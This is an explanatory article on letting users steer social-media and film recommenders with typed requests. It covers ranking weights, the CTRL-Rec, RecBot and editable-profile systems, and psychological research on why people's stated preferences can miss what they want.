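# Steering recommenders by natural-language request, and whether requests match what users want

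## What does it mean to steer a recommender by request?

A recommender is a system that chooses and orders items for a particular person. The items can be posts, videos, films, songs, news stories or products, and on social media the ordered list is called a feed. Recommenders have mostly relied on behaviour, such as what a person clicked on, how long they watched, and what people with similar habits went on to watch. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made it practical to use free text as well. A user can now type a request, which is an ordinary sentence about what they would like to see, and the recommender can change what it shows in response. Dear Algo, a feature of Meta's social network Threads, works this way. Steering is any change that a user makes to a recommender on purpose, whether by a request or by a button or setting.

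Suppose a user, Hanna, writes "less politics, more long history videos". Her request leaves out that she is tired of seeing clip after clip of angry quarrelling between parties, but still wants to know about next month's local election. She does want long history videos, though she usually clicks on short clips. What her request can and can't do depends on how the recommender produces her feed.

### How a recommender builds a feed

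Most large recommenders share a basic design, which Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) describe in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* with help from people who work on such systems. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. Retrieval then makes a fast, rough pass through the remaining items, possibly billions, and picks a few hundred or a few thousand that might suit the user at that moment. Ranking scores each of these items and sorts them by score. Many systems then adjust the sorted list so that the user doesn't get ten items of the same kind in a row.

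The candidate pools are small compared with the number of posts available. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, read the code that X released in 2025 and describe a retrieval stage that gathers about 1,700 posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from other accounts whose posts match the user's apparent interests. On Facebook, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a page updated in June 2026, a lightweight model cuts the posts from a user's friends, groups and pages to about 500 before the final scoring. Ranking scores only the items that retrieval selects, so it cannot recover an item that retrieval leaves out.

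To rank the items in a pool, a model estimates how likely the user is to click on, like, reply to or share each one, and often how many seconds they will spend looking at it. The system multiplies each estimate by a weight the platform has chosen and adds up the results. Facebook (2021) explained the need for weights with an imaginary user, Juan, who is more likely to like a friend's running video than an article, but more likely to share the article. Which should come first depends on how much weight a share gets compared with a like. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, point out that the weights are a judgement by the platform rather than forecasts like the predictions.

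X has published its weights, so we can work out the sum. For August 2026, Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral* lists 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −43 for pressing the "Not interested" button. The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5* gives a weight of 0.004 for each second of viewing. Suppose Hanna's feed used only these four weights, and a model had made the predictions below about a clip of a party quarrel and an hour-long video on the Black Death. The predictions are invented.

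| Prediction for Hanna | Weight | Quarrel clip | History video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 0.5 | 6%, adds 0.030 | 8%, adds 0.040 |
| Chance of a reply | 5 | 2%, adds 0.100 | 0.2%, adds 0.010 |
| Seconds of viewing | 0.004 | 25, adds 0.100 | 15, adds 0.060 |
| Chance of "Not interested" | −43 | 0.2%, takes off 0.086 | 0.1%, takes off 0.043 |
| Score | | 0.144 | 0.067 |

The quarrel ranks first, with about twice the score, even though Hanna is more likely to like the history video and more likely to dismiss the quarrel. It scores higher because of the chance that she will reply and the extra seconds she is expected to spend on it. The weights multiply predicted chances for one viewer, not, as people often assume, the number of likes or complaints a post has already received.

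X's real sum has about sixty terms, by the blog post's count, and is followed by several corrections. The weights also change over time. Li and Gao note that a reply counted 13.5 in the 2023 code. By December 2026, Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, gave a like a weight of about 0.7 and "Not interested" about −56. The table is therefore useful mainly for showing the arithmetic.

The behaviour that feeds such a sum is called engagement. Stray and colleagues define it as what users do in the normal course of using a platform, insofar as people think it correlates with value to the user, the platform or somebody else. Little more than correlation can be claimed, because twenty-five seconds on a quarrel may mean fascination, disgust or a phone left on the table. Platforms know this and use other evidence too. YouTube lists satisfaction surveys among its main signals, alongside watch history and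 likes, and Facebook wrote that its weights followed what people said in surveys was worth their time. Rankings therefore already used people's own statements before anyone could type a request, but only as answers to questions the platform had picked.

### How a request differs from a search and from a button

A search and a request to a recommender can use the same words. If Hanna types "long history videos" into a search box, she gets a list, probably much the same one anyone else would get, and the search ends when she closes it. A request with the same words is supposed to keep shaping her feed tomorrow and next week, when it will apply to videos that nobody has uploaded yet. The feed also has to leave room for everything else she likes and didn't mention, such as music or her sister's holiday pictures.

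*On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (Radlinski, Balog and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar distinction between an acute need and a standing interest. A long search query mostly sets conditions that a result must meet all at once, while a description of someone's tastes must cover their breadth. The distinction is not sharp. *CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for steering by request that accepts one-off wishes, lasting rules ("Never recommend me war movies") and conditional rules, such as no political content after eight in the evening.

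The "Not interested" button also has an effect beyond the moment, but it carries very little information. According to Meta, clicking "Show less" on Facebook temporarily lowers the score of that post and others like it. If Hanna presses the button on a clip of two politicians quarrelling, she might be objecting to politics, the shouting, one of the politicians, or having seen the clip three times already, and the system has to guess which. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* says that such feedback is better than nothing, but that more explicit controls would be far better.

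In a sentence, a user can give the reason for a preference, how strong it is, and any exceptions. In one of the sample profiles that Radlinski and colleagues wrote, the user doesn't generally like violent films "unless they have great cinematography". Users can also say what they want in the future. Someone who has watched party quarrels for a year can say that she would like to stop, which is hard to infer from her viewing history.

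One advantage of the button is that it identifies an actual item, the one Hanna was looking at when she pressed it. A request describes items she hasn't seen yet, in words that she and the system may use differently.

### Three kinds of preference

"What Hanna wants to see" can mean at least three things, and much of the argument about requests depends on which of them a feed should follow.

A revealed preference is what a person seems to want, judging by their behaviour. A man who watches every knife-sharpening video to the end has a revealed preference for those videos, even if he never mentions cooking.

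A stated preference is what a person says they want, in a request, a survey or a setting. Someone who ticks "world news" when they sign up for a news app has stated a preference, even if they never open a story from abroad.

A reflective preference is what a person would approve of having been shown, after informed and unhurried thought. For example, a student starts one episode of a series at eleven in the evening, and the service keeps offering the next until two. Over breakfast, with an exam that afternoon, he wishes the offers had stopped after the first. Hardly anyone reviews what a feed has shown them, so somebody usually has to infer their reflective preferences from other evidence, and neither clicks nor words record those preferences directly.

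Hanna's clicks suggest that she wants short clips and a fair number of quarrels, but she asked for history and less politics. On reflection, she would probably approve of a mixture that includes the history videos, the local election and a few of the short clips, since there is nothing wrong with liking those.

Hanna's request is not necessarily more reflective than her clicks, because she also made it at a particular moment and in a particular mood. She may have written it in a temper after a bad debate, or because she feels she ought to enjoy long history videos. The case for requests relies to some extent on their being reflective. Carroll and colleagues present them as a way to bring in reflective or aspirational wants that are missing from a person's engagement history, and thoughtful long history videos are one of their examples. Stray and colleagues raise the same worry about surveys,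 where people lean towards answers that others would approve of. They also have doubts about behaviour, which can reflect ignorance or low expectations. For example, people can't click on a documentary that never appeared in their feed.

### Where a request can miss

Suppose Hanna has sent her request, and a week later she isn't happy with what she sees.

The problem may be that Hanna's request left out part of what she wanted. She wrote six words and didn't mention anger or the local election. The articulation gap is the difference between what a person wants and what they manage to put into words. Because of it, even a system that understood her sentence perfectly would be working from an incomplete instruction. Some gap is bound to remain. Carroll and colleagues assume that users will spell out only a small part of their preferences, and that the system has to infer the rest from behaviour.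 In Hanna's case the evidence is a history of short clips and party quarrels, which is awkward because that history is what she is trying to get away from.

The system may also mishandle the request. In a misreading, it acts on a meaning the words didn't have. It might class a documentary on the fall of the Weimar Republic as politics and remove it, or apply "long" to the history instead of the videos and fill the feed with videos about dinosaurs. In over-literal following, it does what the words say but misses what the user wanted. It might remove all politics, including the polling date and the candidates' views on a school closure, along with the shouting the user wanted to avoid.

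A system can also understand a request correctly and still be unable to fulfill it. If the request only reorders videos the system has already retrieved, and two of those are long history videos, Hanna can get only two. Bekavac and Mayer report that X's 2025 code dropped every post older than 48 hours before scoring. On a feed with a rule like that, no wording would bring up a documentary posted last year.

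The missing election news could be a fault in Hanna's request, since she should have mentioned it, or in the system, since any sensible reader would have known that people who are sick of party quarrels still vote. The distinction matters because fixing the first would mean helping her write a fuller request, while fixing the second would mean getting the system to look past her wording and perhaps ask her.

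Hanna may also come to disagree with her own request. She wrote it on a Sunday afternoon. On Wednesday, after a long shift, she scrolls past the hour-long documentary on the Black Death at the top of her feed, looking for something short. Or, more seriously, she learns a month later that one of the quarrels she didn't see was about closing her daughter's school. The request may have been complete when she wrote it, and the system may have read it correctly, but she still doesn't approve of the result. The Wednesday case is harder to judge, because scrolling past the documentary might show that the request was a mistake, or only that she was tired and would have been glad to find it there on Saturday.

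The platform may also give the request little effect. A request can enter the ranking as one more term beside the predicted likes and viewing time. In the table above, the history video scores 0.077 below the quarrel clip, so a request that added 0.02 would make no difference Hanna could notice, even if the system had interpreted it correctly and applied it. The effect may also wear off, as it does with Facebook's "Show less". If Hanna sees another party quarrel at the top of her feed, it might mean that her request was too vague, that the system misinterpreted it, or that the platform didn't want to lose the viewing time. She would need to know the weights to tell which, and even in X's public code from 2025, all thirty weights were zero by default and the working values were kept elsewhere.

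## How does a system turn a sentence into a ranking?

The sum that orders Hanna's feed needs a number for each video, so something has to score how well each of thousands of videos fits her sentence. Hanna can't do this herself because she hasn't seen the videos yet. Carroll and colleagues have published a full account of one solution, CTRL-Rec, including the formula, the training data and a small study with real users.

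### One more term in the sum

CTRL-Rec keeps the existing ranking and adds to it. The starting point is the weighted sum from Hanna's table, which for a user u and an item i is

base(u, i) = w₁f₁(u, i) + w₂f₂(u, i) + …

Each f is one of the predictions and each w is its weight. The request, r, brings in one more term:

score(u, i, r) = base(u, i) + w_control × v(u, i, r)

Here v is the predicted approval, an estimate of how satisfied the user would be with the item given what she asked for, and w_control sets how much that approval counts relative to everything else. Platforms usually choose their weights by A/B testing, giving different versions to different groups of users and comparing the results. Carroll and colleagues expect platforms to tune w_control too, but note that a platform could let users set it.

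The old terms stay in the sum to cover the tastes that Hanna didn't mention.

### Where the predicted approval comes from

To get v, Carroll and colleagues used language models only beforehand, to produce examples from which a much faster model could learn. They avoided the obvious method, asking a language model how well each item's description matches the request, because a million items would require a million questions for every request.

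They used MovieLens, a public collection of about 32 million ratings of 87,000 films. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 wrote a summary of each film, covering plot, tone, reception and anything that might upset a viewer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then wrote requests that MovieLens users might make. The requests came in ten types, including passing moods ("need something short"), standing rules, hopes of developing a new taste, and logical conditions such as 1990s horror without zombies. Finally, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B scored randomly chosen films against each request on a scale from 1 to 5.

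Llama's score for a film was the average of the digits it might have given, weighted by their probabilities. If it gave a 20% probability to a 3, 50% to a 4 and 30% to a 5, the score was 0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.1. This average distinguishes between films more finely than a single digit would. The process produced 220,000 simulated preferences.

The next step was distillation, which means training a small, fast model to imitate a large, slow one. Carroll and colleagues trained two embedding models. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. One model, f, produces a list for the user's request, and the other, g, produces a list for the film. Multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results gives the predicted approval:

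v(u, i, r) ≈ f(u, r) · g(i)

The system can compute and store the embeddings of the film lists in advance. When a request arrives, it computes one new embedding and multiplies it with each stored one. Carroll and colleagues estimate that, for ten million items and a thousand simultaneous requests, this is at least a hundred million times more efficient than asking a language model about every item.

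The speed also lets a system use the request during retrieval. If it can score the whole catalogue against Hanna's request, it isn't limited to the long history videos already in her pool.

The results are good but not perfect. For "Movies with a green ogre", the first two films were *Shrek 2* and *Shrek*. The next three, *Kung Fu Panda*, *Jumanji* and *Hook*, have no green ogre. Two more *Shrek* films were missing, so either the catalogue lacked them or the fast model missed them.

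In training, language models stood in for the user both in writing the request, which Gemini did, and in judging the films, which Llama did. Llama's scores were also narrower than the definition of v suggests, because they measured how well a film matched the request rather than how satisfied a particular person would be with it. Two people who ask for "something gentle" may want very different films.

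### Five items and a rising weight

Suppose Hanna's feed has five candidates. The scores for the quarrel clip and the Black Death video come from her earlier table, and the other numbers are invented.

| Item | Base score | Place by base score | Predicted approval | Place by approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party quarrel clip | 0.144 | 1 | 0.05 | 5 |
| Forty-second clip on Roman roads | 0.120 | 2 | 0.60 | 2 |
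| Sister's holiday pictures | 0.095 | 3 | 0.50 | 3 |
| Hour-long video on the Black Death | 0.067 | 4 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Explainer on the local election | 0.050 | 5 | 0.15 | 4 |

With the formula as it stands, the Black Death video overtakes the quarrel once the weight on the request passes about 0.086 (the 0.077 gap in base score divided by the 0.90 gap in approval). At a weight of 0.5, the Black Death video scores 0.542 and the quarrel 0.169, and the base scores hardly matter. Approvals range from 0.05 to 0.95 while base scores differ by at most 0.1, so only a narrow range of weights lets both meaningfully affect the ranking.

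Carroll and colleagues found that adding the raw scores worked worse than ranking the films by each measure and then combining the two rankings. They suspect this was because the two sets of scores were distributed too differently. For Hanna's five items, the combined place is (1 − w) × place by base score + w × place by approval, and the item with the lowest number comes first.

| Weight on the request | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
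|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Quarrel (1.0) | Roman roads (2.0) | Holiday (3.0) | Black Death (4.0) | Election (5.0) |
| 0.2 | Quarrel (1.8) | Roman roads (2.0) | Holiday (3.0) | Black Death (3.4) | Election (4.8) |
| 0.4 | Roman roads (2.0) | Quarrel (2.6) | Black Death (2.8) | Holiday (3.0) | Election (4.6) |
| 0.7 | Black Death (1.9) | Roman roads (2.0) | Holiday (3.0) | Quarrel (3.8) | Election (4.3) |
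| 0.995 | Black Death (1.0) | Roman roads (2.0) | Holiday (3.0) | Election (4.0) | Quarrel (5.0) |

At a weight of 0.2, the system takes the request into account, but Hanna sees exactly the same feed as before. At 0.7, she gets most of what she asked for. Neither column reflects that she wants the election explainer, so it never rises above fourth place at any weight: she rarely clicks on such things, and her request lowers the score of anything political.

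Mixing by place also ignores how far apart the scores are. The Black Death video scores 0.35 higher in approval than the Roman clip, which scores only 0.10 higher than the holiday pictures, but each gap counts as one place.

### What the tests of CTRL-Rec found

The larger of two experiments used no human participants. Carroll and colleagues picked random pairs of MovieLens users and tested how closely the first user's top ten could be made to resemble the second's. Gemini, simulating the first user, was given the current and target lists, wrote a request, received the result and tried again, up to three times. The researchers compared its results with those from the best combination of genre and decade filters that a search procedure could find.

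Filters alone closed much of the distance between the two lists, measured as the difference between their average embeddings. Adding requests reduced the remaining distance by roughly another 30% for pairs with similar tastes and by up to about 45% for pairs with less similar tastes. The number of films the lists had in common also mostly rose, but it fell in one group of less similar pairs.

So some sentences can move a feed a long way towards a given target. But Gemini had access to the target, whereas Hanna has no list of the ten videos she would ideally be watching, and the experimenters kept the best of Gemini's attempts.

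The second experiment tested requests on 19 users of Letterboxd, a site where people rate films. Each spent eight minutes looking for films with genre and decade filters, and eight minutes with the same filters plus a box for requests. Each person therefore served as their own comparison, and the order of the two versions varied. The first four rows below are average ratings on a seven-point scale.

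| Measure | Filters only | Filters and requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations were easy to control | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Could express preferences | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| Satisfied with recommendations | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Finding good films took a lot of effort | 3.4 | 3.6 (not significant) |
| Share of films already seen | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Share of films liked | 0.14 | 0.16 (not significant) |

The difference in expression is by far the largest and the least surprising, because the alternative was a choice of genres and decades. The gains in control and satisfaction are more interesting but less certain, because each has a p-value of 0.046, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Most participants were keen film watchers in their twenties and early thirties, who probably find it easier than most people to describe a film they would like.

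Carroll and colleagues conclude that requests improved satisfaction without reducing engagement. The evidence about engagement is weak, because with only 19 people a sizeable loss could easily have gone unnoticed. "Liked" meant that a participant pressed a button marked "Interested", which is closer to a stated preference than to watching the film. Nobody asked the participants a week later whether they had watched any of their choices or were glad they had.

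The study also hardly tested the balance between requests and engagement, because every participant had the same weight of 0.995 on the request. At that weight, one place on the request list counts as much as 199 places on the engagement list. Engagement therefore couldn't change the order of Hanna's five items, though in a ranking of all 87,000 films, a film at the top of the engagement list could still overtake about four hundred better matches. With only one weight tested, the study can't show how satisfaction changes at lower weights, which a platform would need to know before choosing one.

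One participant started with a detailed query and then made it vaguer because she didn't want "to just be given exactly what I want". Because the weight was fixed so high, a vaguer query was her main way to leave some of the choice to the system.

Instagram, where users can add interests in their own words, provides better evidence on engagement. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) compared videos that matched users' declared interests with other recommendations to the same group of users. People liked 11.55% of the matching videos and 9.90% of the others. But they skipped the matching videos within three seconds more often, by 1.6 percentage points, and spent 10% less time on each. The comparison wasn't randomised, so the requests may not have caused these differences. Whether the requested videos count as a success also depends on whether the platform mainly values likes or viewing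 time.

### Profiles that users can edit

CTRL-Rec uses the request alongside a model of the user's tastes that the user can't read. In 2022, Radlinski and colleagues proposed the more radical step of replacing the hidden model with a language profile, a short, readable description of the user's tastes that the user can edit. One part of the system writes the profile from the user's ratings or behaviour, and another recommends items from the profile alone. Correcting the profile should therefore correct the recommendations.

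They illustrate the idea with an imaginary film fan who liked *The Shawshank Redemption* and *Star Trek* and disliked *The Hangover* and *Saving Private Ryan*. The generated profile says that he likes films about prison and dislikes romantic comedies, and the recommendations include *The Green Mile* and *The Waterboy*. He then edits the profile, removing the mention of prison films and explaining that he dislikes drunken antics but enjoys more refined romantic comedies, and that he wants science fiction to be hopeful. The new recommendations include *Roman Holiday* and *Arrival*. His ratings were compatible with both profiles, so only he could say which was right.

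When a system uses a profile, a language model first judges what the user likes, and the user can overrule it. Guo and colleagues report that 393 Instagram users checked 7,261 interests that Meta's system had inferred about them and rated about 88.5% as accurate. Of the interests they rejected, 41% came from things they had watched without any personal interest, and 29% were interests they no longer had. A system that infers interests from viewing history is prone to both mistakes.

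Unlike the original proposal, Meta's version adds the profile as a layer on top of an ordinary recommender, which keeps its hidden model. The system accepts an inferred interest only if at least three events in the user's history support it. An interest the user adds herself needs no such support and takes effect immediately, and later inferences can't overwrite her edits.

Guo and colleagues also switched off parts of the system for randomly chosen users and measured the share of newly added interests that got a matching video the same day. Removing the extra points in the ranking lowered that share by 8.7 percentage points. Removing the places reserved at the top of the feed lowered it by another 11.1 points, and removing the special search for matching videos lowered it by another 13.7. The size of each drop depends partly on the order of removal, but the results support Carroll and colleagues'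 argument for using requests in retrieval as well as ranking.

Meta has also tried combining a profile with a mixed score. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Shape Your Feed*, describe a system that turns typed or spoken requests into a written profile, and then scores each post as

α × match with the profile + (1 − α) × predicted engagement

The system removes posts whose match falls below a threshold. As in CTRL-Rec, language models supplied most of the training judgements, but Xu and colleagues then refined the scoring with real user actions such as clicking "Show less". On about a thousand examples labelled by people, the finished model was 95.8% accurate. High accuracy is easy to reach here because most posts don't match a given profile, and the model still missed about a quarter of those that did.

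In a test lasting several months, dislikes fell by 2.74% and dismissals by 1.70%. Users in this test could only tap suggested reasons for disliking a post, so it provides little evidence about free text. When Xu and colleagues offered the suggested reasons without changing the ranking, dislikes did not fall significantly, so asking for reasons was not enough by itself.

Editing a profile might also fail to change the recommendations as the user expects, and *SteerEval* (2026) examines whether this happens. Öncel, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations*, test their own profiles by having a language model add or remove one concept at a time, such as a film genre, and checking whether matching items move up or down. The user whose profile is edited takes no part in the test.

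### Commands sorted into rules and leanings

A third approach is to break the request into parts before scoring anything. *Interactive Recommendation Agent with Active User Commands* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) presents RecBot, a system built for online shopping that does this with two language-model programs.

The first component, the Parser, sorts each command into what the user wants and what she doesn't, then divides each group into hard and soft preferences. The system can check a hard preference as a fact, such as a price under $50, while a soft preference is a leaning, such as a taste for romantic films. The Parser also keeps track of earlier commands. In one example from the live system, a shopper asks for long skirts, then light blue, then a price of around 200, then no floral patterns, and the system keeps all four preferences. A new command overrides any earlier one it contradicts.

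The second program, the Planner, chooses among four tools:

- The Filter removes every item that breaks a hard preference.
- The Matcher gives points for resembling what the user wants, partly from the item's description and partly from her past behaviour.
- The Attenuator takes off points for resembling what she doesn't want.
- The Aggregator adds up the points and sorts the items.

Hanna's results would depend mostly on whether the Parser treats her preferences as hard or soft. If it treats "less politics" as soft, the quarrel and the election explainer both lose points. If it treats politics as something to exclude, the Filter removes both, and no number of points can bring the explainer back. Treating "long" as a hard preference would be even riskier, because it would remove the clip on Roman roads and her sister's pictures, neither of which is a long video. That strictness suits a shopper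 looking for one skirt, but Hanna was describing only part of her feed.

Much of RecBot's training and testing relied on simulated users. In the offline tests, GPT-4.1 simulated a shopper with a particular item in mind, and RecBot had up to five rounds to rank that item in its top five. On data from the shopping site Taobao, RecBot succeeded in 41% of tests, compared with 18% for the best competing system. When the simulated shopper's preferences changed halfway through, its success rate fell to 23%.

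The item in mind was always the one that a real customer had interacted with next. The system's understanding of a request was therefore judged by the customer's behaviour, which is an odd standard for a tool meant to capture what behaviour misses. *CRAMER* (Su, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same standard to a different technique, in which the request temporarily switches off parts of an already trained recommender's network. If someone asked for less of what she usually clicks on and then clicked on it anyway, both tests would count the item she clicked as the right answer.

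Tang and colleagues also ran RecBot for three months on the home page of a large Asian shopping platform. Negative feedback fell by 0.71% compared with the old system, and sales rose by 1.40%. But negative feedback rose by 1.6% among the users who had complained most often in the past.

Tang and colleagues had human experts check whether the items RecBot recommended after each command matched it. The experts judged that RecBot had fully met 88.9% of the commands, and the figure was 87.5% when a language model trained on expert judgements did the rating. The close agreement makes this a fairly trustworthy measure of compliance. But the experts could judge the items only against the commands, and the shoppers who wrote the commands did not take part in the judging. An expert who compared Hanna's six-word request with a feed full of long history videos and no politics would have marked the request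 as fulfilled.

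## Can people put into words what they want?

A sincere request can still be a poor description of what someone wants, as Hanna's was.

In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe this articulation gap as a major obstacle to custom feeds. They argue that people strongly want such feeds but don't foresee the choices involved. For example, someone might ask for light-hearted humour without saying how much sarcasm they want, or for news without saying whether they care about neutral reporting. Librarians and psychologists were studying similar problems long before people could type requests to a feed.

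### The want may still be vague

*Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (Taylor, 1968) distinguishes four levels of need that people pass through in forming a question. The visceral need is a "vague sort of dissatisfaction", as INFLIBNET's *14 Models of Information Seeking Behavior* describes it. The conscious need is one the person can describe, but only in a rambling way. The formalized need is a clear statement of that need. The compromised need is the question the person finally puts to the library, worded to fit how the library arranges its material.

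Hanna may have first felt that evenings on her phone left her irritable, then thought of shouting politicians, a history series she had enjoyed, and the election. With more time, she might have worked out that she wanted fewer angry clips on any subject, full coverage of the local election, and long history videos mainly at weekends. Instead she typed six words about topics and length, because she thought a feed could act on those. Popowski and colleagues note that people's theories of how feeds work mostly involve engagement, topics, and the removal of keywords or harmful posts. It would be natural for people to phrase their requests in the same terms.

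Nicholas Belkin's theory of anomalous states of knowledge explains why the early statements are so poor. As Popowski and colleagues summarise it, people have to describe a need while their understanding of it is still incomplete, unstable or inconsistent. Someone who wants to get into jazz can't say which kind she wants, because that is what she hopes to find out. *Generating Usage-related Questions for Preference Elicitation in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2021) gives the example of buying a bicycle. A shop's system might ask how thick the tyres should be when the buyer knows only that she wants to ride to work.

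Taylor's librarian dealt with this by talking to the person and tried to find out the purpose of the question as well as its subject, whereas a text box accepts the compromised need as written. A library user can also often tell whether a book answered her question, but much of what people want from a feed is entertainment, where success is harder to judge. For this reason, Popowski and colleagues expect feed users to drift further from their first intentions, and some of what they want may take shape only as they write.

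### People overestimate what they could explain

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil had people rate how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zip or a can opener, and then write step-by-step explanations of four of them. *Understanding, fast and shallow* reports that people claimed a better understanding before writing the explanations than after. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth.

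Popowski and colleagues think something similar happens with feeds. People confidently ask for "funny posts" without working out which posts the instruction would let in. They also tend to plan for everything going well. When Hanna wrote "less politics", she pictured the quarrels disappearing but not the election news disappearing too.

The comparison is imperfect, because the illusion is stronger for mechanisms than for facts or procedures such as cooking pasta. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* also describes it as larger than people's illusions about how well they can recall a film. Hanna's taste in videos isn't a mechanism, and she may know it much better than how a zip works. But her request's effect on the feed depends on a mechanism. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people can confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing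 how its parts make it work. Hanna uses her feed every day, so she could easily be too confident about how her six-word request will change it.

In the CTRL-Rec study, film watchers felt much better able to express their preferences with a request box. This result calls for caution because people can feel they have expressed a preference fully when they haven't.

### Looking for reasons can change the choice

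Asking herself why she enjoys certain videos may not help Hanna improve her request. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people are directly aware only of the results of their mental processes, not of the processes themselves, according to *Telling More Than You Can Know*, a set of lecture notes on their work. For example, a person knows that she chose pasta over pizza, but her explanation may sound right without being the real reason.

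In the same way, Hanna knows she enjoyed the video on the Black Death, but she may think she liked its length when she actually liked the presenter's calm voice. If so, a request for "long" videos would bring her hour-long programmes with excitable presenters. She could still reliably point to the video, because that requires knowing only that she liked it.

Searching for reasons may also change what people choose. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 students compare brands of strawberry jam. Students who analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with expert ratings than students who hadn't. A second study found the same effect in 243 students considering college courses. Agreement with experts is a debatable standard, though, since a student can like a jam that experts don't.

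A later experiment used a better standard, the person's own satisfaction. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993), students evaluated five posters and chose one to take home. According to Mind Hacks' *When giving reasons leads to worse decisions* (2013), two posters showed paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, including photographs of cats with funny captions. Half the students gave reasons for liking or disliking the posters, and the others explained why they chose their degree subject.

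The students who hadn't analysed the posters rated the paintings at about 7 out of 9 and the humorous posters at about 4, and 95% of them chose a painting to keep. Students who gave reasons for their opinions favoured the humorous posters more than the first group did, and three weeks later they were less satisfied with their choices. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people who look for reasons concentrate on features that are easy to put into words and sound plausible as reasons, such as a joke about a cat rather than the appeal of water lilies.

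A request box also favours features that are easy to put into words, because the user can only send words. But we can't tell from the experiment how often this leads to a bad feed. The students analysed posters in front of them and made a single choice, whereas Hanna wrote a quick sentence about videos she hadn't seen and can change it next week. Still, the result makes it risky to assume that a longer request with more reasons will be closer to what she later approves of.

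### People may ask for what sounds good

Hanna may have asked for hour-long documentaries partly because they sound more respectable than forty-second clips. A request in a public post has an audience, but people can also try to sound respectable in private.

Social desirability, the tendency to give answers that others would approve of, is one possible explanation for a mismatch reported in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, January 2026). They studied when people want an AI program to draft an email for them. The 50 participants regularly handled email at work, and the scenarios cast them as a project manager at a large technology company.

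GPT-5 wrote 16 scenarios, one for every combination of four features: urgent or not, hard or easy to write, from an important or less important sender, and routine or new. Each participant saw 15 pairs and chose the scenario in each where they would rather have help, for a total of 750 choices. Participants then ranked the four features by how much they thought each had mattered.

To compare the rankings with the choices, Lai and colleagues gave each scenario a higher score the more often people preferred it to others. They measured how strongly each feature correlated with these scores, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation. They also built two simple rules for predicting choices, one weighted by participants' rankings and the other by these correlations.

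| Feature | Correlation with choices | Weight from rankings | Weight from choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to write | 0.597 | 30% | 55% |
| Important sender | 0.244 (not significant) | 20% | 22.5% |
| Routine email | 0.244 (not significant) | 10% | 22.5% |
| Urgent | About 0 | 40% | 0% |

The rule based on what people said predicted 57.7% of choices correctly, while the rule based on what they chose predicted 61.3%. Giving all four features equal weight predicted 58.9%, slightly better than following the rankings.

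Lai and colleagues overstate this result by calling it a complete inversion of preferences. Participants ranked effort second, with an average rank of 2.18, compared with 2.06 for urgency. Among people comfortable with AI, effort ranked slightly ahead of urgency. The difference in accuracy is about 27 of the 750 choices, and the rule using behavioural weights had an advantage because its weights came from those same choices.

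A correlation near zero also doesn't prove that urgency had no effect on individuals. If half the participants wanted help with urgent emails and the other half didn't trust an AI with them, their preferences would cancel out, even though everyone would be right to say that urgency mattered. Participants did seem keener on help with urgent emails that were routine than with ones that were new, although this could be due to chance.

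Lai and colleagues suggest that saving effort sounds less professional than meeting a deadline, and that stressful deadlines are easier to remember. They didn't test these explanations separately. To support the second, they note that urgency appeared in 20.3% of the reasons people gave while choosing, but in 66% of their reflections afterwards. However, the reflections also covered more themes, 2.8 on average compared with 1.03. Urgency's share of all the themes mentioned rose only from about 20% during the task to 24% afterwards.

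The study applies only partly to recommenders. Its participants ranked the causes of their choices, while most requests just name the content someone wants. Hanna can want history videos without knowing why. The findings are more relevant to a language profile or a settings page where users say what generally matters to them, such as a video's length, subject or presenter. The study also used imaginary emails, so even its "behaviour" data were participants' statements about when they would want help.

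### A minute of writing can be worth five films

Despite these problems, short descriptions of taste can be useful. *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders* (Sanner, Balog and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such descriptions could replace ratings for new users, about whom a recommender knows almost nothing.

The 153 participants first wrote a short paragraph about the films they liked and another about those they disliked. They then named five films they liked and five they didn't, and wrote the descriptions again. In the second phase, each person rated 40 films from 1 to 5, judging any they hadn't seen from a picture and a short plot summary. Twenty of the films were random picks from more and less popular titles, and the other twenty were recommendations based on the person's earlier answers.

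The descriptions were often very general. For example, one participant liked comedies because they were cheerful and good to watch with friends, and avoided horror films because they were frightening to think about when alone. A language model with 62 billion parameters used such descriptions to rank the films. It usually did best when it was first given examples from three other people.

The measure of success, NDCG@10, gives more credit for placing highly rated films near the top of a list of ten. A film rated 5 earns 4 points, a 4 earns 2, a 3 earns 1, and anything lower earns nothing. Points count for less further down the list, and the total is divided by the highest total any ordering could earn. If someone rates three films 5, 3 and 1, listing them in that order scores 1. With the usual discount for position, the reverse order still scores about 0.57.

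| Method | Randomly picked films | Films not yet seen |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.532 | 0.511 |
| Most popular first | 0.624 | 0.534 |
| Best conventional method, using named films | 0.644 | 0.577 |
| Language model, using named films | 0.636 | 0.572 |
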